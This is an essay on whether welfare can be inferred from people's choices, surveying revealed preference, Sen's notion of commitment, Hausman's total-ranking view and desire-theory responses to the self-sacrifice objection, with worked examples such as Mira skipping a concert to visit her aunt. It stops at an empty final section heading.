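# Inferring welfare from choices when people act from commitment

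## Choice, preference and welfare

Economists and policy analysts often infer people's welfare from their choices because they cannot measure it directly. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. In cost-benefit analysis, for example, an analyst takes the amount someone would pay for a cleaner river as a sign of what that person prefers, and counts satisfying that preference as a gain in welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

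A witness may testify against a dangerous employer because he thinks it right, even though he expects to suffer for it. His choice is free and well informed, but it is poor evidence that testifying was good for him. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called motives of this kind "commitment". Philosophers and economists disagree about what can be inferred from such choices, and designers of software that learns from records of human choice face the same difficulty.

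### From choice to welfare in two steps

Economists use "choice" to mean an action, such as putting a loaf in the basket, and not the deliberation before it. A preference is usually understood as a state of mind, and it is always a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone who likes tea has a preference only if they rank it against something else, such as coffee. Welfare has no agreed definition. Some theorists identify it with material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, others with the fulfilment of a person's wishes, and others with a mental state such as happiness.

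Economists have often joined the three notions in a chain:

*She chooses x over y, so she prefers x to y, so she is better off with x than with y.*

Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes this as the received view in welfare economics and argues against it. Some economists leave out preference and define welfare directly in terms of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer count one policy as better than another for an individual exactly when she would choose it, given the opportunity. The philosopher Hausman's *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) quotes their definition as an example of a mistaken view of welfare.

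Inferring welfare from choices starts with inferring preferences from choices. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from a person's choices, in which x ranks at least as high as y if she chooses x from some set of options that includes y. The choices must also be consistent. The usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y but not x from any set containing both. Someone violates the axiom if she takes only the pear from a bowl holding a pear and an apple, but only the apple once a plum is added.

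If the axiom holds and she would choose something from every set, her ranking is transitive. Suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, that y ranks at least as high as z, and that all three are available. If z is among her choices, the axiom requires that y is too, and if y is, then so is x. Since she would choose at least one of the three, x must be among her choices, and so x ranks at least as high as z.

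Economists usually write such a ranking as a utility function, which gives each option a number so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. Hausman illustrates this in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* with a shopper named Jill, who lists foods on lined paper. She puts the foods she prefers on higher rows, and foods between which she is indifferent on the same row. Any numbers can represent her ranking as long as higher rows get higher numbers. If bread is above bananas and bananas are above apples, she can use 3, 2 and 1, or 900, 2 and 1.5. Both sets of numbers represent only the order of the rows, so the 900 does not show how much she likes bread.

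Choices among gambles permit a finer scale if Jill's preferences over them meet some further consistency conditions. Let an apple have utility 0 and bread utility 1. If Jill is indifferent between a banana for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of bread and a 30 percent chance of an apple, the banana's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers now indicate how strongly she prefers one food to another. Even so, the numbers and gaps do not measure happiness. The word "utility" suggests that they do because economists inherited it from the utilitarians, some of whom did mean a sensation. Saying that Jill maximizes utility means only that she ranks no available option above the one she takes.

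The second link, from preference to welfare, does not follow from any of this. A saint and a miser can both have consistent rankings, so consistency does not show that people prefer what is good for themselves. An economist who wants the link has to add one of two premises. The first defines welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. The second is the claim that people want above all what is good for themselves and know what that is. The definition needs a philosophical defence, whereas the claim about people can be tested against ordinary evidence about their motives and knowledge.

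### Why economists found the chain attractive

Before the 1930s, welfare economists such as Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou worked in the utilitarian tradition, in which the good of a community is the sum of its members' utilities. Vilfredo Pareto had already argued that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and that social scientists should therefore confine themselves to rankings. Sen recounts in his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, how Lionel Robbins and others then persuaded economists that comparisons of utility between persons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote in 1938. Samuelson's proposal of the same year answered a different worry, about using mental states to explain even one person's behaviour. Either worry gave economists good reason to work with what people choose, and in what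 order.

The practical gain was large, because choices are public and easy to count. Fanciullo notes that if the chain holds, an economist needs only actual choices to measure preference and welfare and to predict how a change of policy will affect people. From the 1940s onward, many welfare economists relied on a single test, the Pareto comparison, by which a change is an improvement if it raises everyone's utility. When utility is only a place in a ranking, an economist can apply this test without asking how anyone feels. But the result still depends on the second link, because a change that moves everyone up their own ranking is sure to make them all better off only if they rank things by their own welfare.

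Relying on people's choices also has a moral appeal, because an economist who does so makes no claim to know their lives better than they do, unlike an official who overrides their choices for their own good. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* contains a qualified version of this idea, in which regulators should presume in favour of people's self-regarding choices if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias, though the presumption can still give way on grounds of welfare. A self-regarding choice concerns the chooser's own life, so the presumption does not obviously extend to what people do for others out of duty. In any case, respect for a person's decision is a reason to let her act on it, but it gives an analyst no reason to count the decision as a benefit to her.

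### Commitment, sympathy and Mira's evening

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) criticizes the inference from choice to welfare by examining people's motives. According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), Sen's argument depends on a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare, as when their suffering makes one feel worse. Commitment is acting on a principle, or out of concern for others, in a way that one's own expected welfare does not explain.

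The blog essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes a passage in which Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment by how a person responds to knowing that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick, she feels sympathy. If she feels no worse herself, but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is a commitment. Sympathy leaves the link between choice and welfare more or less intact, since a person who stops what sickens her gains relief. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

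A person who acts from commitment may still choose what is best for her own welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in the welfare she expects from her choice. Someone who keeps a promise because she made it may enjoy doing so, and she has still acted from commitment if the enjoyment was not her reason. Commitment makes it hard to infer welfare from choices when it leads a person to choose something other than what would benefit her most.

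Mira has a ticket for a concert on Friday evening, but she spends the evening with her ailing aunt because she thinks she ought to. She would enjoy the concert far more. When she misses a visit, she thinks she should have gone, but she isn't racked by guilt and she sleeps well. If guilt would have spoiled the concert for her, one could argue that the visit gave her some peace of mind and was the better evening for her. But it wouldn't have, so she gives up a pleasure and gets no comparable relief in return.

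Whether Mira's choice breaks the link from choice to preference or the link from preference to welfare depends on what "prefer" means. In everyday speech, Mira would prefer the concert but visits her aunt anyway, so the first link fails. Economists usually use the word differently. In Hausman's example, Bonnie would have liked to go out with her friends but stays home because she has promised to babysit. An economist would say that, because of the promise, she prefers to stay home. If "preference" includes every influence on choice apart from beliefs and constraints, then Mira prefers the visit, and the second link fails instead. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen complains of this ambiguity. He says economists give a person one ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual behaviour. Under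 either meaning, we cannot infer from Mira's visit that it makes her better off.

A defender of the chain can reply that welfare includes more than enjoyment, and that Mira's life goes better for her because she looks after her aunt. That may be true of some people, but it is a claim about what makes a life go well, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that she chose the visit.

### Ignorance, weakness of will and lack of options

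Choice and welfare also diverge for a more familiar reason, which is that people can act on false beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead, does not know that she has taken a potion, and poisons himself. Hausman uses the scene to argue against revealed preference. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, but he actually prefers eloping and does not know that he can. The example also weakens the claim that the chain makes access to minds unnecessary, because an observer must assume something about Romeo's beliefs to infer his preference from his act. Romeo would have chosen differently if he had known the truth, whereas Mira already knows how good the concert will be and still goes to her aunt's.

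Weakness of will is a failure to act on one's own judgement. For example, a smoker who has resolved to quit lights a cigarette while still thinking it best to quit. Mira, by contrast, does what she judges she ought to do. If her will had weakened on Friday, she would have gone to the concert and enjoyed herself more, so her stronger will left her with a worse evening. Her decision need not be irrational either. Fanciullo notes more generally that a person may prefer, without any irrationality, to take on a harm in someone else's place, and that her perfectly rational self might prefer the same.

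A lack of options also misleads observers. Jill prefers bread but takes a banana, because the shop has run out of bread or she cannot afford it. Both links may hold for the foods she can get: she prefers the banana to the apple and is better off with it. But an analyst who forgets that she couldn't get bread may wrongly conclude that she most wants a banana, or that she is doing well. Jill would choose differently if she could get bread, whereas Mira passed up a more enjoyable evening that she had already paid for.

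A neighbour who sees Mira ring her aunt's bell on Friday cannot tell whether she is acting from duty, has forgotten the date of the concert, has lost the ticket, or likes her aunt's company best. Sen wrote that evidence about commitment cannot come from observing actual choices alone and must draw on other sources, including introspection and discussion.

Mira's evening raises several questions. Is a preference a ranking of everything that matters to her, including duty, or only of some of it? Can she get exactly what she most wants and be worse off for it? When is a choice good evidence of the chooser's welfare, and can economists who set out to correct people's mistakes make any use of a choice that contains none? Would the answer change if she did feel guilty at the concert, or proud at her aunt's bedside? When a government adds up welfare, should it count the aunt's comfort twice, once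 for the aunt and again because Mira cares about it? Similar questions arise about a niece who gives up her evenings because she has never had the money for a ticket, or because her family taught her that nieces do this. What would a computer program infer that Mira wants if it had only the record of a hundred such Fridays, and what should it then offer her?

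## Whether preference is one ranking of everything that matters

In everyday speech, we would say Mira prefers the concert, but in an economist's sense of the word she prefers visiting her aunt. Sen and Hausman disagree about which sense economists should adopt. Sen thinks that no single ranking can represent everything economists want it to, and that people who act from commitment sometimes choose against their preferences. Hausman wants economists to keep a single notion of preference, a total ranking, which compares options by everything the person considers relevant to her choice. On this view, Mira's sense of duty helps form her preference rather than competing with it.

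### Sen's case against a single ordering

Sen began criticizing revealed preference in 1973. In *Rational Fools* he used the term "definitional egoism" for defining a person's interests by whatever she chooses. Sen points out that anyone who chooses consistently then appears to maximize her own utility, whether she is an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant. This conclusion follows from the definitions, so it gives no information about anyone's motives.

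Sen's complaint is that economists use one ordering to represent several things. Mira ranks the concert above the visit by her own interests, but the visit above the concert by what she ought to do. A single ordering cannot represent both rankings. The complaint would matter little for an egoist who believed that selfishness was right, because her interests and her moral judgement would coincide. For Mira, an economist may decide which ranking the ordering represents, but then needs something else to represent the other. In 1977, Sen suggested a ranking of rankings, in which a person compares the different orderings she might act on.

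In the 1980s Sen separated the assumption of self-interest into three parts, as Cudd explains in *Commitment as Motivation*. The first is that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes. The second is that her only goal is her own expected welfare. The third, "self-goal choice", is that she always chooses whatever best serves her own goals, selfish or not. Economists readily give up the first, since it would rule out even sympathy, such as feeling miserable because a friend is ill. Mira violates the second if she accepts a worse evening to make her aunt comfortable. But she might still satisfy the third, because her aunt's comfort would then be one of her own goals. Sen claimed that some commitments violate the third as well.

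Sen goes beyond the familiar point that people aren't always selfish. He claims that choices can be counterpreferential, with a person knowingly choosing something other than what she prefers. He also claims that a person can act without pursuing any goal of her own.

### Two boys and two apples

Sen illustrates commitment with a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large apple. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken if he had chosen first, and A says the small one. B replies that A then has no reason to complain, because he has the small one.

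B's reply would be good if A had been moved by sympathy. A would then have taken the small apple because B's pleasure in the large one meant more to him than eating it himself, and he would be just as pleased now. But A is angry, so Sen infers that he would probably have acted from commitment, taking the small apple because manners required it even though he wanted the large one. B has treated a choice A would have made out of politeness as evidence of what A wanted.

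It is unclear how much the story proves. Peacock discusses the economist Geoffrey Brennan's doubts that it demonstrates commitment at all. *Sen's Apples* uses it to explain one type of commitment, following a social norm at one's own expense. A's anger is ambiguous evidence for that, since he may be angrier about B's manners than about the apple, and even a boy who enjoyed other children's treats could resent someone for grabbing.

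Nor does the story establish that A would choose against his preference. Suppose that he cares about who does the taking as well as who gets which apple, and ranks the possibilities from best to worst as follows:

1. B takes the small apple and leaves him the large one.
2. A takes the small apple himself.
3. B takes the large apple.
4. A takes the large apple himself.

When A chooses, only the second and fourth outcomes are open to him, so he takes the small apple. When B chooses, A hopes for the first and gets the third. A has one consistent ranking, always acts on it, and still has grounds for complaint. Sen accepts that people can have rankings like this, and in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) he argues that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. It remains open whether good manners are something A wants or a limit on how he pursues what he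 wants.

### A constraint that looks like a preference

Sen's 1997 paper also shows that an observer may be unable to tell a limit of this kind from a preference. Suppose Mira has three options for Friday, which she likes in this order: going to the concert, watching a film with her aunt, and playing cards with her aunt. Her rule against leaving her aunt alone on a Friday excludes the concert, so she watches the film.

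If S is the full set of options, K(S) the set Mira's rule permits, and R her ranking by liking, then she picks the best member of K(S) according to R. An economist can construct a second ranking, R\*, by keeping the order of the permitted options and moving every forbidden option below them. In R\* the film comes first, then cards, then the concert. As long as the rule permits something, Mira's choice is also the best option in S according to R\*, because R\* puts every permitted option above the forbidden ones and orders the permitted options as R does. Mira therefore behaves exactly as if she had no rule and were maximizing R\*.

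A drawback of the construction is that R\* may have to change with the set of options. Suppose boy A's rule is never to take the largest apple while someone else still has to choose. Offered a large apple and a small one, he takes the small one. If someone adds a giant apple, his rule lets him take the large one, and he does. He has now chosen each of these two apples when the other was available, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no fixed ranking of the three apples yields both choices.

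A defender of the single ranking can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "the large apple when it is the biggest" and "the large apple when there is a bigger one" count as different options. This reasonably describes what A cares about. But an economist who may redescribe the options whenever the menu changes can make any pattern of choice look consistent, so consistency is no longer evidence of anything. The economist needs an independent reason to think the person sees the options as different, and that reason must come from knowing about her rule.

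Sen accepts that the as-if representation is mathematically valid but denies that it turns the rule into a preference. According to R\*, Mira ranks an evening of cards above the concert. Yet she had been looking forward to the concert all week and would be delighted to go if her cousin offered to sit with the aunt. R\* correctly gives her choice from these three options, but she did not reach that choice by thinking the concert worse than cards.

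### Hausman's total ranking

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen in rejecting revealed preference and in thinking that preferences are complex and often incomplete. He disagrees about the remedy. Sen would have economists recognize several notions of preference, whereas Hausman would have them keep one and investigate the many factors that determine it. He developed the position in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, derives it from five axioms that he finds in economists' practice:

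1. *Completeness.* Of any two alternatives, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z.
3. *Context independence.* Whether she prefers x to y does not vary with the context or with the other alternatives on offer.
4. *Stability.* Her preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
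5. *Choice determination.* If she knows what is feasible, she never chooses an alternative when she prefers another feasible one, and if she prefers one alternative to all the rest, she chooses it.

Economists usually state only the first two as axioms, but Hausman thinks they rely on all five. He does not think any is strictly true. Nobody can compare every pair of alternatives, and Sen notes that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. The third axiom is especially demanding. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on what he had for dinner and whether he is wearing a good suit, so strictly speaking he can only rank complete states of the world that differ in the number of scoops. Hausman regards the axioms as idealizations that are accurate enough for some purposes, such as predicting which car someone will buy from a short list.

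His argument about commitment depends on the fifth, choice determination. Suppose Mira's preferences left out her sense of duty. On Friday she would prefer the concert and know she could go, but she would not go, which choice determination rules out. If preferences are to determine choices once we know a person's beliefs and constraints, they have to reflect everything else that influences her choices, including moral commitments. A counterpreferential choice is then impossible, unless the person is wrong about what is available.

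On this view, as in the definitional egoism that Sen attacked, people always do what they most prefer, but Hausman does not take preferring something to imply anything about self-interest. He argues that "A prefers x to y" neither entails nor follows from "A believes that x is better for A than y". His example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to regain the Senate although she is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her interests, or even that a Democratic Senate would be better for her. The inference also fails in the other direction, since Mira believes that the concert would be better for her but, in Hausman's sense, prefers the visit.

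Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of Hausman's book, counts four arguments for using "preference" to mean a ranking by everything that matters to a person, and gives the most weight to one about game theory. Suppose two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get £3 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £4 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns £1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but many people cooperate. If they rank the outcomes by money alone, this is a prisoner's dilemma and their cooperation is a puzzle. Hausman replies that the sums of money only partly describe the outcomes. Someone who cooperates because she thinks it fair does not rank the outcomes by money alone, so she is playing a different game. A theorist who leaves fairness out of the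 cooperator's ranking cannot work out what she will do.

Lehtinen accepts that the payoffs in a game should include everything that moves the players, but thinks Sen has a possible answer. Preferences and beliefs don't determine the outcome of a game without a solution concept, a rule for deriving the players' moves from them. Commitment could be part of that rule, although Lehtinen admits that this would be hard to formalize and that it would be hard to say when to apply it.

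Hausman also answers Sen's claim that a commitment is a constraint. In one of Sen's examples, a passenger in a window seat lowers the shade because his neighbour wants to play a silly computer game. Hausman says that courtesy is not a real constraint, because the passenger could leave the shade up. If the passenger's acceptance of courtesy does rule that out, Hausman argues, then lowering the shade is what he most prefers, and an observer who thinks otherwise has misdescribed his options. Lehtinen replies that it is not very plausible that Sen, as the passenger, preferred to lower the shade, and that Sen was not mistaken about his own options.

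Hausman is right that courtesy differs from a broken shade. Jill cannot buy bread that the shop does not have, whereas Mira could use her ticket. But this doesn't show that courtesy or duty is one more consideration in a ranking, because a rule might settle which options a person takes seriously before she compares them. Hausman's view leaves room for this. He defends total rankings as a tool for explaining and predicting choices, but calls them "a very poor choice" for anyone trying to understand how people deliberate. Sen is describing deliberation when he says that a rule removes options.

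### Acting without a goal of one's own

Sen's more radical claim is that commitment can lead a person to act on something other than her own goals. The philosopher Philip Pettit raised the main objection in 2005, and Cudd builds on his distinction between two kinds of commitment. In a goal-modifying commitment, Mira takes account of her aunt's loneliness and comes to want to relieve it. She is then acting on her own goal, so her action is easy to explain. In a goal-displacing commitment, she acts on her aunt's goal or a family norm without adopting it as her own.

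Pettit finds the second kind unintelligible. We make sense of what someone does by finding a goal she has and a belief that the action will serve it. Mira rings the bell because she wants her aunt to have company and thinks her aunt is at home. If we remove all her goals from this explanation, we no longer know why she rang, or even whether ringing was something she did rather than something that happened to her. Cudd argues that if the motive comes from outside the agent, the behaviour does not express her agency, and if the motive is her own, it has not displaced her goals.

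One reply is that a person can have reasons for acting that are not goals. Sen wrote in 2005 that people can have good reason to follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even unselfish ones. The passenger in the window seat doesn't care whether his neighbour plays the game, and perhaps would rather he read a book. He lowers the shade because he thinks he should not stand in the neighbour's way. Pettit could answer that the passenger's goal is to be considerate. That may be true of some passengers, but if every reason for acting counts as a goal, then people pursue only their own goals by definition, much as they maximized their own utility by definition. Sen would not have to deny Pettit's thesis if it were true only in this sense.

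Cudd offers a different reply, based on what she calls tacit commitment. People absorb social norms and follow them without thinking about them. She imagines Anil, who picks a mango because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland. He is not being authentic to achieve something else, such as impressing his girlfriend. Cudd proposes that agency consists in responding to norms, and that setting and pursuing one's own goals is only one way of doing so. Her account fits habits well but is less help with Mira, who knows exactly what she is giving up and why.

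The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that Sen doesn't explain why committed action is rational if it does not aim to satisfy the agent's preferences. Cudd answers this for the prisoner's dilemma, where two people who act on a shared norm of cooperation get £3 each, and so do better by their own rankings than two people who pursue those rankings directly and get £1 each. This explains why a pair of people would want both of them to have the norm, but not why either should keep to it, because someone whose partner cooperates could still get £4 by defecting. Sen suggested in 1986 that a choice is rational if the person would not reject it on reflection, and that reflection need not maximize anything. Mira's visit passes this test easily, but she still has to decide what counts as a good reason.

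### Whether a total ranking is a state of mind

The philosopher Erik Angner argued in 2018 that Hausman commits economists to an implausible psychology, in which people form preferences by weighing every relevant consideration. Hausman replies in his 2023 essay that a "total" ranking is the opposite of a partial one and need not be carefully considered. A ranking of Mira's evenings by enjoyment alone would be partial. Her total ranking includes whatever actually influences her, and some of it may rest on whim or ignorance. Even if she set off for her aunt's without thinking, she would still have preferred the visit. Hausman concedes that some of his earlier wording invited Angner's reading. He also grants that leading post-war economists refused to say anything about the mental side of preference, but he thinks they misdescribed their own practice.

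The philosopher Johanna Thoma defended a form of revealed preference in 2021. She identifies preferences with actual or hypothetical choices, and argues that the preferences in decision theory are too finely specified to be states of mind. People may prefer coffee to tea, but they don't have in mind a ranking of coffee on a calm morning, coffee before an important meeting, and coffee in every other possible circumstance, as context independence would require. Hausman agrees that they don't, but points out that choices are no more finely specified. An observer can see only that Thoma drank coffee on one day and tea on the next. Whether preferences are choices or states of mind, context independence is an idealization, and the theorist has to judge which differences in circumstances matter.

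Thoma and Hausman also disagree about beliefs. In an example from Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better, but goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes Vesuvio is closed. Thoma proposes describing Tony as choosing only among the places he believes are open. Hausman objects that the two men then make different choices, and that nobody could discover this by watching them enter the same restaurant. He adds that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about what someone would choose if she believed she had certain options, and that such a disposition is already a mental state.

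Guala argued in 2019 that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that committees, animals and robots can have them. Hausman accepts this criticism and now limits his mental account to human preferences.

The exchange matters less to the dispute about commitment than one might expect. If Mira's preferences are her choices, then she prefers the visit because she chooses it, and her preference includes duty as fully as Hausman's ranking does. The two accounts differ in what else she can prefer. On Hausman's account, Mira can prefer that her aunt recover, although she will never have the chance to choose it, and this preference may help explain why she visits. Hausman makes the same point about voters, whose preferences about who should win explain how they vote although no single voter chooses the winner.

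### What the dispute changes about Mira

Much of the disagreement about Mira is verbal. Sen can say that she chose against her preference, and Hausman can say that she chose against her ranking by enjoyment but in line with her total ranking. They agree that she expected to enjoy the concert more than the visit, and that she visited because she thought she ought to. Lehtinen doubts that their views differ much, except on whether counterpreferential choice is possible.

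But the choice of words can hide real differences between people. Mira's duty might be one consideration among others, which a good enough concert, perhaps her favourite singer's last, would outweigh. Or it might rule out concerts altogether, however good the music. Hausman can represent both cases, the second by ranking the visit above every concert. An economist who records only that Mira prefers the visit, and then estimates how much money would change her mind, assumes that some amount would, and her choice on one Friday does not support that assumption.

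Weakness of will is harder for a total ranking to represent. Suppose Mira goes to another concert the following Friday while still believing she ought to be with her aunt. If preference determines choice, she preferred the concert that evening, so she did what she most preferred on both Fridays. Sen's separate rankings let us say that she acted on her moral judgement the first time and failed to do so the second. According to Lehtinen, Hausman accepts that his notion of preference does not let economists discuss weakness of will, but thinks they are justified in using it anyway. That seems right if they want to forecast how many ticket-holders will turn up, but it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know which of her two choices Mira would endorse.

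Neither position in this dispute justifies inferring welfare from choice. Sen rejects the inference because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare is only one. Hausman's total ranking includes those same considerations, so it supports the inference no better. He thinks preferences can be evidence of welfare under certain conditions, but his proposal makes the difference between preference and welfare clearer. The more a preference includes besides a person's own good, the less we learn about her own good from her getting what she preferred.

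## Whether getting what you want can make you worse off: the self-sacrifice objection

The desire-satisfaction theory defines a person's welfare as getting what he or she wants, which leaves no gap between preference and welfare. If Mira wanted above all to visit her aunt and did so, her evening seems to have gone as well for her as it could.

"Satisfaction" does not refer to a feeling here. Rain satisfies a farmer's desire for rain even if he is abroad and never hears about it. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version of the theory, in which only things that people want for their own sake matter. Each time a person gets such a thing, she gains welfare equal to the intensity of her desire, and each time she fails to get it, she loses the same amount. Her welfare over any period is the sum:

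*welfare = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires*

The theory appeals to philosophers who think that a person's good must be something she could care about. Peter Railton wrote that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it might fail to engage him. A person who finds opera tedious, for example, gains nothing from sitting through a great one. But people also care about things outside their own lives, and some are willing to suffer for them.

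### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, argued that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. His target was the view that an agent's self-interest is whatever she most wants to do, all things considered. Defenders of this view, such as Richard Brandt, had already allowed for ignorance by considering only what a person would want if she had full information. The argument has three premises:

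1. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.
2. If the agent is also fully informed, then what she most wants to do is best for her. (This is the desire theory.)
3. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary and informed, but some available alternative would have been better for the agent.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that every voluntary and informed act is best for the agent. Under premise 3, self-sacrifice requires a voluntary and informed act that is not best for the agent, so nobody can ever sacrifice herself.

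Overvold gives the example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes his death look like an accident. The eldest son starts college four years later, and all four go on to happy and rewarding lives. The father seems plainly to have given up his own good for theirs. But he knew what he was doing and did what he most wanted, so the theory implies that dying was the best thing for him.

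The argument is a precise version of Sen's complaint about definitional egoism, and Brandt accepted it in 1982. It applies to small sacrifices as well as to the father's, but not to every act that feels like a sacrifice, because "self-sacrifice" here means a net loss. Someone who skips holidays to save for a house expects to gain overall. A donor whose guilt at keeping her money would have left her worse off has not sacrificed anything in this sense either.

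Connie Rosati rejects premise 3. In 2009 she proposed that self-sacrifice is the loss of part of oneself, such as one's life, a limb or a central project, and that it need not lower one's welfare. The father would then count as sacrificing himself even if his death was best for him. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, answers with the case of a man who donates a kidney to a stranger and wakes to learn that the stranger is a billionaire, who gives him a large share of a fortune. The man has lost part of his body but is much better off, and it would be strange to call the outcome a sacrifice.

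Rosati's definition also does not resolve the original difficulty. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Sheila has a disease that will destroy her memory. She could cure it with cheap medicine, but prefers to spend the money on rebuilding a war-ravaged city. Whether or not we call this a sacrifice, she seems to have made herself worse off, and defenders of the desire theory still have to explain how that is possible.

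### Counting only desires about oneself

Many defenders have answered Overvold by restricting which desires count, something they already had another reason to do. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again, and he never learns that the stranger was cured. If every desire counts, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He describes a narrower "Success Theory", in which only a person's preferences about his own life affect his welfare.

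Overvold proposed a stricter limit, under which a desire counts only if its satisfaction requires the agent to exist at the time. The father's desire that his sons go to college doesn't meet this condition, since they can and do go after he dies. If we ignore it, we count only what he wanted for himself and lost by dying, so his death was a sacrifice.

The restriction excludes too much. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, describes a fan whose heart's desire is that her team win tonight. If they win, something has surely gone well for her, although the result is not a fact about her. The same is true of parents whose children flourish. A defender could reply that a mother also wants to be a good parent, which is a desire about her own life, but almost any concern for others can be rephrased this way. Mariqueo-Russell's example is the desire that *I* help you learn to ride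 a bike. If I buy you the bike at great expense, it is hard to believe that I gain as much as I would from satisfying an equally strong desire for something of my own.

This problem is especially serious for duties, because a duty usually concerns what the agent herself does. A man who wants not to commit tax fraud has a desire about his own conduct, so it counts, and he satisfies it by paying his taxes. Yet people are tempted to commit tax fraud because honesty costs them money. Overvold's stricter condition does not help, since the taxpayer is alive when he pays. The restriction therefore gives the right result for the father, whose sons benefit after his death, but the wrong one for many people who are still alive when acting on their principles makes them worse off.

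Brandt came to think the restriction was not worth defending. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he finds it counterintuitive and rejects desire theories altogether. One of his reasons is that we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Another is that desire theories give no sensible account of a person's good when her desires change.

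### Adding up satisfactions within each life

Heathwood (2011) keeps every desire and rejects premise 2. He separates two theories that philosophers often run together. Under *life preferentism*, one life is better for a person than another if she prefers it, or would prefer it if fully informed. Overvold's argument succeeds against this theory. Under *desire satisfactionism*, one life is better than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfaction over frustration. To compare the lives the father could lead, we total the satisfactions and frustrations of his desires within each one, rather than asking him which life he prefers.

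The totals can conflict with his preference, as an invented example shows. Suppose his desire for his sons' education has an intensity of 100, and he would otherwise live another 30 years with a balance of +10 a year from everything else he wants. If he dies, his total is +100. If he lives, he loses 100 because his sons miss college but gains 10 × 30 = 300, so his total is +200. He prefers to die, and this voluntary, informed choice leaves him 100 units of welfare worse off than living would.

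This theory has two other advantages besides allowing for self-sacrifice. A person's attitude to her life as a whole may change, so life preferentism could imply that the same life is good for her overall when she is 20 and bad when she is 60. A sum over the whole life stays the same. The summing theory also explains simple mistakes without appealing to ideal information. If I want to go cycling and don't know that it will rain, cycling is still bad for me, because I will strongly want to be elsewhere once I am wet.

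But the result depends on how long the father has left. With 15 years instead of 30, living would give him −100 + 150 = +50, which is less than the +100 from dying. Dying would then be best for him, although most of us would still say that he gave up 15 good years for his sons. The theory in Heathwood's 2005 paper reduces this problem because it says that a person benefits from getting something only if he wants it at the time he gets it. The father is dead when his sons start college, so he gains nothing from it. Living is then better for him if he has more than 10 years left. But with five years left, he would have −50 if he lived and 0 if he died, so dying would still be better for him. Heathwood has shown that desire satisfactionism allows for self-sacrifice, but he has not shown that it correctly identifies which acts are self-sacrifice.

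An opponent might also doubt that anyone could prefer a life in which he knew he would get less of what he wanted, because any feature that attracted him to that life would be one he desired, and so would add to the total of what he got. Heathwood answers that we can know about our future desires without being moved by them now. For example, I may refuse to see the dentist even though I vividly appreciate how much I will want to have gone.

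His other example involves no weakness of will. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she lives decadently and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares whether they do. She would satisfy far more of her desires in the decadent life, but she chooses the life of toil because she is benevolent now. The example seems to require only ordinary benevolence, and it answers the objection.

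### Alice at the soup kitchen

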